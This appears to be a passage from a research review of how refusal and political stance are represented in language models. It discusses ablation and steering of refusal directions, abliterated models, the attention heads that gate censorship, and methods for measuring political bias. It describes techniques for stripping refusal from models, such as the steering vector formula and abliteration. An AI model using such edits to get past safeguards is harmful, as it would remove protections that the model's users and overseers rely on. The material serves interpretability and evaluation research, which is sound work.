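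With the political direction ablated, Qwen3-8B, by contrast, described the wrong event in 39 per cent of 96 answers, for example replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and gave a wrong date in another 20 per cent. A further 14 per cent of answers lost the topic, 19 per cent were incoherent and 1 per cent were accurate. (The paper's text gives a combined 72 per cent for wrong events and dates, which roughly matches its table only if answers that lost the topic are included.) Ablating the safety direction produced no wrong events. Frank infers that Qwen's political direction also carries factual knowledge, so removing it damages what the model knows about the topic.

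The strength of the edit suggests another explanation. Frank's version of ablation includes a factor α:

h' = h − α(h·v)v, which gives h'·v = (1 − α)(h·v)

Only α = 1 removes the component. For Qwen3-8B, Frank used values from 2 to 20, which reverse it. At α = 5, a component of 10 becomes −40, four times as large and in the opposite direction. Activations so far outside their normal range could produce factual errors even if the direction carried no factual knowledge. A follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), acknowledges that an edit with α = 5 is not an exact projection.

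The safety direction is an imperfect control for this problem. Political questions probably have a smaller component along it than along the political direction, so the same α would have changed their activations less. A fairer test would use α = 1 for both directions, or change the activations by the same amount in both cases. Frank repeated the test on new prompts to avoid choosing and evaluating α on the same ones. But the unedited model refused none of the new prompts, so the ablation had no refusals to remove.

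Frank also suggests that political and safety refusals may share a mechanism in Qwen3-8B, arguing that ablating the safety direction removed political censorship. The classified answers do not support this. After the ablation, 35 per cent were still refusals, 23 per cent were evasive and none was fully accurate. Refusals may have fallen, but the paper does not report the refusal rate for the same questions in the unedited model.

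### From detecting a topic to refusing

A model can detect a sensitive topic without refusing to discuss it. Probes for political sensitivity generalised well in every model Frank tested this way, but the models behaved very differently. Human reviewers read 32 answers from each model to sensitive questions in Chinese. They found propaganda in 94 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and rated 88 per cent of GLM-4-9B's accurate and 59 per cent of Phi-4-mini's evasive.

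Models also differ in what makes them refuse. Some of the Chinese models declined even a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini declined only provocatively worded prompts, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. Its refusals on political subjects may be ordinary safety refusals triggered by hostile language.

In the follow-up, Frank looked for the attention heads that turn detection into refusal. Frank paired a sensitive question with a closely matched control, such as one about Tiananmen and one about the Berlin Wall, then swapped a single head's output between the two and measured how much the swap changed the model's likelihood of giving the control's answer.

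Frank swapped the outputs of ten heads in Qwen3-8B between the sensitive prompt and the control prompt, and one head in layer 17 stood out. Putting its control output into the sensitive prompt closed 1.1 per cent of the gap between the two prompts. Putting its sensitive output into the control prompt had an effect equal to 0.3 per cent of the gap. These effects are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Disabling the head also reduced the contributions of five of six later heads that promote refusal. Frank calls the layer 17 head a gate and the later ones amplifiers.

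When Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B refused harmful requests, the order of events was similar to that in Qwen's political censorship. Disabling the gate reduced the contributions of three of five later heads in Phi and two of three in Gemma. But Frank studied political censorship in Qwen and harmful requests in the other two models. The results suggest that political and safety refusals can have a similar structure, and don't show whether any one model uses the same heads for both. Running both sets of prompts through one model would test this.

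Disabling the gate alone also had little effect on behaviour. Phi still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests, but only 8 of 33 when Frank intervened on ten heads across several layers. Refusal in that model depends on many components, consistent with the several routes to refusal that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

The follow-up also helps to explain why a political direction can seem powerful in one test and weak in another. By Frank's automated count, Qwen3-8B refused only nine of 120 questions on 15 sensitive subjects: all eight about Tiananmen and one of the eight about the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Political refusal in this model is therefore largely refusal to discuss Tiananmen. Steering against the political direction reduced refusals of the Tiananmen questions from 100 per cent to zero, but there were hardly any other refusals to remove.

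### Refusing without reasoning

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found a visible difference between political and safety refusals in three Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Such models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but these sometimes left the reasoning section empty, which Cyberey and Evans call thought suppression.

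| Model size | Harmful requests refused | Share of those refusals without reasoning | Sensitive prompts refused | Share of those refusals without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 7% | 15% | 25% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 23% | 19% | 32% | 97% |
| 32 billion | 26% | 10% | 44% | 95% |

These models usually reasoned before refusing a harmful request, and in one printed example the reasoning refers to guidelines. They almost never reasoned before refusing a prompt about Chinese politics. This is good evidence that the two kinds of refusal begin differently, but a model that skips its reasoning may still use the same refusal direction to decline.

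Thought suppression is also associated more with the topic than with refusal. The models skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75 per cent of sensitive prompts, but in roughly half of those cases they answered instead of refusing, often repeating the Chinese government's position. The separation between topics is imperfect. When asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, which counts as a harmful request, the 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning and praised China's "core socialist values".

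For that model, Cyberey and Evans computed a thought-suppression direction by comparing prompts where it skipped its reasoning with prompts where it didn't. Sensitive prompts scored highest along this direction on average, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. Steering against the direction restored the reasoning and, in the printed examples, produced answers to questions the model had refused. Their main results don't show whether the same steering also weakened refusals of harmful requests, which a test of separability would have to measure.

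In eight other models, they computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, weighting each request by how strongly the model refused or complied. Steering against this direction cut refusals of unsafe requests on SORRY-Bench to 6 per cent or less in all eight models. In one example close to political refusal, Llama-2-7B declined to write a social media post arguing that euthanasia is ethically permissible, but agreed to help after steering. The direction thus removed a refusal to argue one side of a moral controversy, which suggests that political and safety refusals share some of their mechanism in Llama-2. However, this is a single example, and the model's refusal described euthanasia as illegal or unethical, so it may have treated the request as harmful rather than political.

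### Removing political refusal and keeping safety refusal

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) provides the best evidence that political and safety refusals can be separated. It measures edited models' political refusals on 340 sensitive prompts about China and their safety refusals on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. For Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model with 80 billion parameters, it tests eight steering vectors, from four methods and two sets of training prompts.

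| Model and vector | Political refusals | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, best vector | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 80 billion parameters, other seven vectors | 92% → 27–67% | 99% → 81–92% |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion parameters, without reasoning | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

The best vector alone shows that the two kinds of refusal can be separated behaviourally in this model. This is unlikely to be luck, because no other vector kept more than 92 per cent of the safety refusals. The edit also lowered the score on difficult engineering questions from 77 to 68 per cent, but the score on school mathematics hardly changed.

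The other seven vectors show how easily a researcher could have reached the opposite conclusion. With a simple difference-in-means vector from prompts about China, political refusals fell to 33 per cent but safety refusals also fell, to 81 per cent. Anyone who had tried only that vector would have reported clear entanglement. The best vector came from more varied prompts and a method that corrects for the uneven spread of activations. In its basic form, the correction is

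v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), rescaled to length one

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for refused and answered prompts, Σ is the covariance of the activations for answered prompts, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The inverse gives less weight to axes along which ordinary prompts vary a lot. The method also weights prompts by how clearly the model refused or answered them. Neither the method nor the varied prompts was sufficient alone. The same method kept 90 per cent of safety refusals with the narrower prompts, and simpler methods kept 84 to 92 per cent with the varied ones.

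García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the two smaller models do worse because they represent all kinds of refusal similarly. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because there were eight candidate vectors for the large model and only one for each small model. The large model's architecture also differs, with only part of the network active for each token. One would want to see the same search in the small models before attributing the difference to size.

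The paper also defines refusal more broadly than most. The language model that classified the answers counted state-aligned narratives, evasions and vague replies as refusals. The fall from 92 to 24 per cent may therefore mean both that the tested model declines less often and that it repeats the official position less often when it answers, which is a change in political content. The paper doesn't report the two separately, so it can't show whether removing refusals alone would have left the content unchanged.

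The safety result is also open to some doubt. García-Ferrero and colleagues set a target of 30 to 40 per cent for political refusals, because some of the prompts could count as incitement to insurrection or other serious crimes. The best vector pushed the rate below that range. It may have removed some refusals they would have wanted to keep, and JailbreakBench, which covers harms such as fraud and disinformation, might not reveal the loss.

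The best vector was also used in reverse, to make the model refuse more. Applied weakly, it raised refusals of questions about politics around the world from 25 to nearly 50 per cent, with little effect on general prompts. These questions covered subjects such as the European Union and Britain's health service, so the vector was not specific to China. Applied more strongly, it raised political refusals to 72 per cent and modestly increased refusals of general prompts. Attempts to reach 100 per cent made the model refuse most general prompts too.

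This pattern fits the simple model in which many inputs feed one shared refusal direction. The vector would point mainly along the political input, with a small component along the shared direction. A small push would then change mainly political refusals, while a large one would move the model far enough along the shared direction to cause refusals of every kind. On this account, political and safety refusals have separate inputs but share a final step, and an edit can be selective as long as it acts on the inputs.

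García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread over many dimensions "rather than concentrated in a single direction", because the ten largest entries of the vector make up only 1.9 per cent of its total magnitude. But a single direction can have thousands of non-zero entries. The number of large entries depends on the coordinate system and does not show how many directions control refusal.

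### Official narrative in place of refusal

Political control shapes some models' answers without making them refuse. Frank asked four Qwen models the same 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Another model, Gemini, scored the answers that weren't refusals from 1 (neutral) to 5 (fully in line with the Chinese government).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
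| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The newest models answered every question, and their answers followed the official narrative. Gemini also marked two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short scripts, as resembling refusals. A test that counted only refusals would rank the newest models as the least censored. On matched questions about Western countries, all four models scored about 1.

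Refusals rose before they fell, and even the oldest model had a narrative score above 4, so narrative did not steadily replace refusal. In Frank's 24-prompt follow-up, refusals also rose and then fell, from 4 to 33 to 0 per cent, but the narrative score rose more steeply, from 2.62 to 5. Automated judges tend to overstate political framing, so the order of the models is more reliable than the exact scores.

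The language of a question can also affect whether a model refuses it. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Zhipu, gave detailed answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused 3 of 16 and scored an average of 3.75 on the rest. It evidently had the information even when it refused. An ablation tested only in English could therefore miss most of a model's political refusals.

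Steering a model along the same political-sensitivity direction can produce either refusals or slanted answers. Frank steered Qwen3-8B along this direction on control questions that had nothing to do with China. Refusals reached 75 per cent on controls matched to questions about Xinjiang or internal party politics. The model never refused controls matched to questions about Hong Kong and Falun Gong, but it slanted its answers. The percentages are rough because there were only eight questions per subject.

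Qwen3-8B also has features that directly promote official narratives. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models at once, to find features that only one of them has. Steering upwards along some of the features found only in Qwen made the model produce Chinese government narratives in response to the open-ended question "What's on your mind?". Steering downwards had no interpretable effect.

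If narrative has its own features, ablating refusal may not remove it. Qwen3.5 would have few political refusals to remove, so the edited model could be just as partisan as the original. Qwen3-8B does refuse, and the outcome there is harder to predict because the answer that replaces a refusal could either be factual or repeat the official narrative.

### Refusal when political features are missing

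In the refusals discussed so far, a model recognises a topic and declines to discuss it. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) propose that a model may also refuse because it lacks the representations needed to answer. They compared Gemma-2-9B with Llama-3.1-8B on 126 political statements covering subjects such as welfare, abortion and taxation. Their experiments concern left-right politics, unlike those on Chinese censorship.

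Kabir and colleagues steered Gemma and Llama towards conservative answers with two methods, one of them based on differences between average activations. Gemma gave more conservative answers and never failed to respond. Llama's answers shifted less, and it failed to give a usable answer in 5.5 to 10.5 per cent of cases on average, depending on the method and on whether the prompt included an argument. The researchers also counted sparse autoencoder features and found that about seven times as many were active in Gemma as in Llama for a typical statement. They describe Gemma as having more "ideological depth".

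To test whether missing features cause refusals, researchers set 71 political features in Gemma to zero. Before the ablation, Gemma failed to answer at most 3 per cent of prompts on any topic. Afterwards, the rate rose on most topics, reaching 17 per cent on one. Many of the new failures were generic safety-style refusals. Removing political content from the activations made Gemma refuse more, so political content and refusal are not causally independent in this model.

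The explanation is less certain because, as Kabir and colleagues concede, some failures may reflect a general loss of ability, although the model fell back on a refusal more often than it failed to follow instructions. They report no comparison with 71 non-political features of similar strength, which would show how much of the effect is specific to politics. This control is especially important because they selected features that strongly influence the model's output.

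The comparison between the two models is even weaker evidence about missing features. The autoencoders came from different projects, and the one for Llama was trained on the base model, not the chat version that Kabir and colleagues tested, so some of the difference in feature counts may come from the autoencoders. Also, when Llama adopted a conservative persona, its refusals were concentrated on socially contentious subjects, including LGBTQ+ rights. A general shortage of political features would not obviously produce that pattern. Safety refusals would produce it if Llama treats some conservative positions on these subjects as close to hate speech.

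Ablating the refusal direction could help distinguish the two explanations, but Kabir and colleagues did not do this. If Llama refuses because it classifies a conservative answer as harmful, the ablation should reveal the answer. If Llama lacks the features to construct that answer, the ablation should produce vague or incoherent text.

### Left, right and the refusal direction

Frank's cosines concern sensitivity to topics, so they don't constrain the angle between stance and refusal. A search found no published cosine between a left–right direction and a refusal direction, though one may exist.

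The closest result concerns personas. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that a persona direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, so steering towards that persona also pushes against refusal. The overlap is clearly larger than for random directions, whose cosines stayed below 0.05 in absolute value, but overlaps of this size are common between directions for real concepts. The persona was also not defined by political leaning.

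A stance direction does not necessarily share this overlap. Kim and colleagues asked for statements by politicians on both the left and the right, so any effect of adopting a persona on refusal should largely cancel when a probe separates the two sides. The effect would not cancel if the model were more inclined to refuse one side's personas, as Llama's behaviour in Kabir and colleagues' experiment suggests it might be.

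The missing cosine between the political and refusal directions would be easy to measure in Llama 3.1 8B, where Tam found a partisan direction in the residual stream and Cyberey and Evans found a refusal direction. They used different layers, so one direction would first have to be recomputed at the other's layer. Tam's direction may also reflect the subjects and style of congressional tweets, so a sizeable cosine would need to be checked by repeating the measurement with a direction built from opposing statements on the same questions.

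## How can a change of stance be told from a new willingness to answer?

Removing refusal can change a model's score on a political questionnaire without changing its views, most simply because the edited model answers questions it used to decline. So a difference between its scores before and after the edit doesn't by itself show that its views changed, whatever the cosine between stance and refusal.

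### The same answers, a different score

Suppose a questionnaire has 100 items, and the original model answers 40 and declines 60. Of its 40 answers, 28 lean left, so it scores 28/40 = 70 per cent. Ablating the refusal direction makes the model answer everything. It repeats its earlier 40 answers, and of the 60 new ones, 30 lean left and 30 lean right. The score is now (28 + 30)/100 = 58 per cent. The model appears to have moved 12 points to the right, though none of its earlier answers changed.

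In general, if the original model answers a share a of the items, a share s of those answers lean left, and a share t of the new answers do, then

shift in score = (1 − a)(t − s)

which here is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.12. The shift can't exceed the share of items that the original model declined. Selection therefore matters a great deal for a model that declines most political questions and very little for one that declines 2 per cent of them.

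The remedy is to compare the same items. On the 40 that both versions answered, the score is 70 per cent before and after. This comparison also guards against the opposite mistake of missing a real change of stance. If 8 of the 28 left-leaning answers had switched sides and 50 of the 60 new answers had leaned left, the overall score would still have been (20 + 50)/100 = 70 per cent.

The 60 new answers need to be reported separately because the original model declined those questions, leaving nothing to compare them with. If it had answered all 100 items, its score could have been anywhere from 28 to 88 per cent. Asking the original model the declined questions many times, as Rozado did, can narrow that range if it occasionally answers. Repeating the other 40 items is also useful. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the original model may change a few answers between two runs.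 Only changes beyond that number are evidence that the edit had an effect.

### Saying yes more often

Many political tests ask whether the model agrees with a statement, so acquiescence, a general tendency to say yes, can look like a change of stance. On the Political Compass Test, agreeing that globalisation should serve humanity rather than corporations moves the score left, while agreeing that one would support one's country, right or wrong, moves it in the authoritarian direction. A model that became more agreeable would move on both axes without any change in its politics. Its score would also rise on a measure like the one in *SteeringSafety*, which counts agreement with left-leaning statements.

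Removing refusal could plausibly make a model agree more often, because refusals often begin with "No". Agreement has room to rise, since Gurgurov and colleagues found that all seven of their unedited models chose "disagree" slightly more often than "agree".

To separate agreement from stance, researchers can put both sides of a question to the model and compute a paired score:

d = P(yes to side A) − P(yes to side B)

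The table uses invented probabilities for two statements, one in favour of raising the minimum wage and one against.

| | Yes to raising it | Yes to not raising it | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After, if the model says yes more often | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| After, if its stance has changed | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Someone who asked only about raising the minimum wage would see the same increase, from 0.60 to 0.75, in both cases. The paired score changes only when the stance changes. The sum of the two probabilities measures acquiescence, and it rises from 1.00 to 1.30 only when the model says yes more often to both questions.

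The cancellation is exact only if both probabilities rise by the same amount, which is impossible when one is already too close to 1. Suppose the edit multiplies the odds of a yes by six for every statement. The probabilities rise from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.90 and 0.80, so d falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The ratio between the two odds stays at 2.25, which makes it a safer measure when a model says yes to nearly everything.

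Refusals can also distort d. If the original model declines each question half the time and otherwise answers as in the first row, it answers yes with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and d is 0.10. Removing refusal would double d without changing the model's stance. Researchers should therefore calculate d from answered questions only and report refusals separately. The statements need to be exact opposites, because a model whose answers favor abolishing the minimum wage would reject both "raise it" and "keep it as it is".

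### Forced choices and open answers

A questionnaire that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" reduces the selection problem, because the model has to answer every item before and after the edit. But as Tam argues, it also rules out a balanced answer, such as saying there are arguments on both sides when asked whether the government should regulate corporations more. The model's score could therefore reflect either a political lean or default choices that happen to match the answers scored as liberal. Tam's unfinished sentences, by contrast, left the model free to hedge.

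This explains how the two formats can give different results, but it doesn't show that the lean is an artefact. If a model's forced choices fall on the same side across dozens of unrelated questions, something systematic is producing them. Open prompts can miss a lean, since a model that writes balanced summaries might still favour one side whenever a task requires a choice.

Open prompts can produce less neutral text than multiple-choice questions. Gurgurov and colleagues describe an earlier study by Röttger and colleagues in which Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 expressed more ideology in open answers, while multiple-choice questions often led to neutrality or refusal. But Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) that requiring a letter as the answer can suppress refusal. The effect of a format therefore seems to depend on the model, the subject and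 the exact instruction. If a format already suppresses refusal, ablating the refusal direction will change little, and the test could miss a political effect that users would see in conversation.

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores depend on how the test is run. They used analysis of variance, which tests whether scores differ between conditions by more than chance, rather than factor analysis in its usual sense of a search for hidden dimensions. They gave the test's 62 items to four open models, using ten wordings of the prompt and eight combinations of text-generation settings. The settings made little difference. The wording strongly affected economic scores and had a less consistent effect on social ones.

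Kamal and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on eight data sets, four political and four neutral, and repeated the test. They counted each model, task and axis separately and found significant shifts in scores in 26 of 32 comparisons after neutral training and 24 of 32 after political training.

An abliterated model's weights also differ slightly from the original's, so a shift on the Political Compass Test might be no larger than any small edit would produce. A study therefore needs a random edit of equal size as a control. It also needs several wordings of each prompt, because the effect of fine-tuning depended on phrasing in two of the four models, Gemma and Mistral.

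The statistical evidence is probably weaker than the paper's very small p-values suggest. Each version of a model took the test 80 times, but the generation settings hardly mattered, so the eight runs with each wording were nearly identical. Kamal and colleagues also discarded any test in which a fine-tuned model left some items unanswered, which removed 187 of the 2,880 planned tests. The results therefore under-represent the models that most often failed to answer.

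Language affects how much of a questionnaire a model answers. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the 62-item Political Compass Test to seven models in 14 languages. On average, Llama-3.1-8B gave no usable answer to 0.5 items in English, 27.0 in Spanish and 29.3 in Russian. Aya-Expanse-32B gave none to 0.7 items in English and 24.8 in Persian. The paper's text calls these numbers percentages, but its table labels them as counts, and the reported averages and spreads fit only counts. As in their steering tests, not all of the unusable answers are refusals.

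Comparing Llama's politics in English and Russian therefore means comparing a nearly complete questionnaire with about half of one. But selection can't explain all the differences between languages, because Qwen-3-14B answered almost every item in every language and its social scores still differed significantly in 49 of the 91 language pairs.

The gap between English and Chinese refusal rates that Frank found in GLM-Z1 also appeared in three other models, which refused no sensitive questions in English but 12.5 to 18.8 per cent in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused 12.5 per cent in English and 25 per cent in Chinese, but this difference may be due to the questions rather than the language. All the Chinese questions were accusatory or provocative, while half of the English ones were milder. If Qwen3-8B's four English refusals were all in the harsher half, it refused 25 per cent of comparable questions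 in both languages.

### People and AI models as judges

Open answers avoid the problems of forced choice, but a judge, usually another language model, must classify each one as a refusal, an evasion or a political position. Frank compared how AI judges and a person sorted the 96 answers from the three-model ablation experiment into eight categories. Gemini's category matched the person's for 54 per cent of the answers, and Claude Haiku's for 57 per cent. When Frank merged the categories into three (invented facts, refusals and everything else), agreement rose to 87.5 and 89.6 per cent.

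Most of the disagreement concerned evasion. The person marked 16 per cent of the answers as evasive, Haiku 32 per cent and Gemini 45 per cent. Of the 43 answers that Gemini called evasive, the person agreed on only 14 and called about half of the others partly factual. A second person agreed with the first almost perfectly on which of these answers were evasive, so the category is not hopelessly vague. On a separate set of 128 answers in Chinese, however, two people agreed about evasion only moderately better than chance.

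These errors are large enough to reverse a result. In the human labels given earlier, ablating the safety direction cut evasive answers from 6 to 5 and raised partly factual ones from 5 to 11. Across all 96 answers, Gemini marked about 15 of the 23 partly factual ones as evasive. A judge that made this mistake equally often in every condition would count about 9 evasive answers before the ablation and 12 after it, a rise where the human labels show a slight fall.

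Frank tried 20 models as judges and found that some refused to classify answers about politically sensitive subjects. Dropping the answers a judge won't score can introduce a selection effect, even if the tested model answered every question.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic score refusal

Both companies have published political-bias evaluations that use open-ended prompts and give refusal a score of its own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests for covering only a narrow part of everyday use. Its own test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. A grading model looks for five kinds of bias:

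- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- declining a political question without a valid reason.

The grader also combines all five measures into a score from 0 to 1. GPT-5's combined scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models. Fewer refusals alone could lower the combined score, so readers need the separate scores to interpret it. OpenAI reports that political refusals were rare and that the GPT-5 models improved on all five measures, so fewer refusals can't account for the whole improvement.

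Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political sides. A grader separately scores whether the model helps both sides equally well (even-handedness), whether it acknowledges opposing views, and whether it refuses. As with the score d, pairing the requests means that a model that becomes more helpful to everyone isn't counted as more favourable to one side.

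But the scores for refusal and even-handedness are not independent, since refusing only one request in a pair also makes the treatment of that pair uneven. The published totals sometimes show that refusals can't explain all the unevenness. Llama 4 scored 66 per cent for even-handedness and refused 9 per cent of the time. If that rate counts individual responses, it refused about 243 times, which could have made at most 18 per cent of the pairs uneven. Since 34 per cent were uneven, at least 16 per cent must have been uneven for some other reason.

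The same calculation is inconclusive for a newer model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, without a system prompt. Even-handedness rose from 94.9 to 98.3 per cent, while refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. That is about 46 fewer uneven pairs and 81 fewer refusals, so the drop in refusals could account for the whole gain. Anthropic attributes the gain to more equal treatment of requests for persuasion and for humorous stories that argue a position, but the earlier inequality may have been Mythos 5 refusing one side more often. Scoring only the pairs in which both models answered both requests would show whether even-handedness also rose when neither model refused.

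The grader also has to recognise refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92 per cent of the pairs that both graded, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar evaluation. But two graders can agree and both be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, in some of the pairs on which the two models disagreed, GPT-5 gave a rating of even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such a grader could miss that a model was politely avoiding requests from one side.

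Neither company's main score shows which side a model favours, so the score could stay the same if an edit turned a left-wing bias into an equally strong right-wing one. To study the effect of removing refusal, researchers could keep Anthropic's pairs but rate the quality of the help given to each side and subtract the right's rating from the left's. They would use only pairs that the model answered in full both before and after the edit.

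## Does removing refusal change political stance?

Removing refusal changes some models' political answers much more than others'. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) compared an American and a Chinese model with their abliterated versions, which have refusal removed, on questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Abliteration hardly changed the American model's stance, but it moved the Chinese model's answers away from the Chinese government's position.

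Removing refusal could change a model's political answers for at least three reasons. The model may already have had a view that refusal kept it from stating, in which case the answers should change most on questions it used to decline. The edit may instead make the model more inclined to agree, so that it says yes more often to both sides of a question. Or the edit may disturb something unrelated to refusing. Answers could then change even on questions the model never declined, and the direction of the change could differ between models.

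### Left and right in *SteeringSafety*

The *SteeringSafety* benchmark includes a test of left–right political stance. Siu and colleagues used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, targeting refusal, hallucination and bias in turn, and then tested the steered models on 17 data sets. The political test uses 750 items from TwinViews, which pairs left-leaning statements with right-leaning ones. The model chooses one statement from each pair, and its score is the percentage of left-leaning choices. The effect of steering is the difference between the steered and unsteered models' scores.

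This format avoids two of the problems with questionnaires. A tendency to say yes doesn't affect the score, because the model has to choose between two statements. Refusals can't remove items from the score, because Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answer letters instead of reading the model's reply. They switched to probabilities after finding that 35 per cent of Gemma's written answers and 67 per cent of Llama's were not valid choices.

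Comparing probabilities can also mislead, because it counts a slight preference as a full vote even when the model would almost always decline. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.02 and B 0.01, and would otherwise decline. The test counts this as a vote for A. If the probabilities after ablation are 0.45 and 0.50, the vote switches to B, although the first vote was hardly evidence of a view.

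Only two of the five methods removed much refusal under the standard settings. Ablating a difference-in-means direction led to harmful answers on 78 to 80 per cent of the validation requests in Qwen and Llama. A variant that resets the component to its average on harmless requests did so on 54 to 65 per cent across the three models. The three methods that add a direction never exceeded 7 per cent. The standard results for Gemma include no plain ablation because every candidate failed a check that rejects edits with too large an effect on ordinary text. An average over all five methods therefore mostly describes edits that left refusal in place.

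As explained earlier, the entanglement score can hide a political shift because it averages over many data sets, 16 of them when the target is refusal. If an edit moved political choices by 20 points and changed nothing else, the score would be

√(20² / 16) = 5 points

and an edit that moved all 16 results by 5 points would get the same score.

Siu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking often compromises normative judgement, a category that covers political views and commonsense morality. The effect on commonsense morality alone could account for that conclusion. When they repeated the side-effect analysis without the political data, the category still changed by 9.7 points under refusal steering, mostly for the worse. When they discuss what refusal steering changed, they highlight sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking, not political views.

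The political swings they emphasise came from steering against hallucination. Edits meant to stop a model from contradicting the text in front of it moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right, especially without the check on ordinary text. These swings are evidence that an edit with no political aim can shift political choices, and should not be cited as effects of removing refusal. The two models moved in opposite directions, as would be expected if the shifts were collateral damage from the edits. In one setting, though, the same kind of edit also partly removed Llama's refusals, so the two effects are not always separate.

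Siu and colleagues suggest that such side effects come from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. An edit along one direction would then disturb every feature that overlaps with it. Accidental overlaps could easily differ between models, which fits the opposite political shifts in Gemma and Llama. But they did not test the hypothesis, and its simplest version predicts that larger overlaps cause larger side effects, while Raj found almost no such relationship. In an earlier version of their paper, Siu and colleagues suggested instead that different behaviours share mechanisms for interpreting the prompt, which could produce side effects even between perpendicular directions.

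### Taiwan and Tiananmen

Ko tested Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a 74-billion-parameter model from the American company NVIDIA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Ko compared each model with an abliterated version that somebody else had published. The Bolt edit makes some matrices insensitive to the refusal direction in their input, while the Qwen edit stops matrices from producing output along it. Each pair ran with the same software and settings, so only the weights differed.

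The test consists of 22 pairs of opposing statements. In the 16 pairs about sovereignty, one statement fits the position of the Republic of China (ROC), the state that governs Taiwan, and the other fits that of the People's Republic of China (PRC). In three pairs about 1989, one statement fits the documented record and the other fits the PRC position. The last three pairs are controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Each model judged every statement in English, in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. Ko converted the Traditional text to Simplified character by character, so the wording stayed the same.

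The score is the paired score from the previous section, averaged over pairs and over three phrasings of the question. It runs from −1 (the PRC side) to 1 (the ROC side). "Yes" and "no" together accounted for 98 to 100 per cent of the probability on average, so refusals could have distorted the score only slightly.

Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, openly supports the ROC side and proposes the ROC's constitution as the reference for factual questions. Someone who preferred the opposite reference could reverse the sign of every score without changing the size of any shift. The choice of statements is harder to correct for. Some sovereignty pairs concern who governs Taiwan, while others concern who should decide its future or whether unification is inevitable, so the score mixes factual accuracy with stance.

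The table gives the results for the 19 pairs on sovereignty and 1989.

| Model and script | Yes to ROC side | Yes to PRC side | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, Traditional | 0.62 → 0.71 | 0.09 → 0.12 | +0.05 |
| Bolt, Simplified | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.31 → 0.35 | +0.06 |
| Bolt, English | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.12 | +0.05 |
| Qwen, Traditional | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.59 → 0.33 | +0.30 |
| Qwen, Simplified | 0.39 → 0.47 | 0.69 → 0.53 | +0.25 |
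| Qwen, English | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.50 → 0.34 | +0.38 |

### Bolt says yes more often

After abliteration, Bolt agreed more often with both sides. Ko calls this acquiescence, and it may explain even the small rise in the score. An edit that multiplies the odds of a yes by the same factor for every statement can change the paired score without changing stance (see the previous section). With a factor of 1.5, a probability of 0.62 rises by 0.09 and a probability of 0.09 rises by only 0.04, so the score rises by 0.05, as Ko observed in Traditional Chinese. In English, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.6 on both sides. The odds rose clearly more for the ROC side only in Simplified Chinese (by a factor of about 1.5, against 1.2 for the other side), so stance may have changed slightly there. These factors are rough because they come from averages over many statements.

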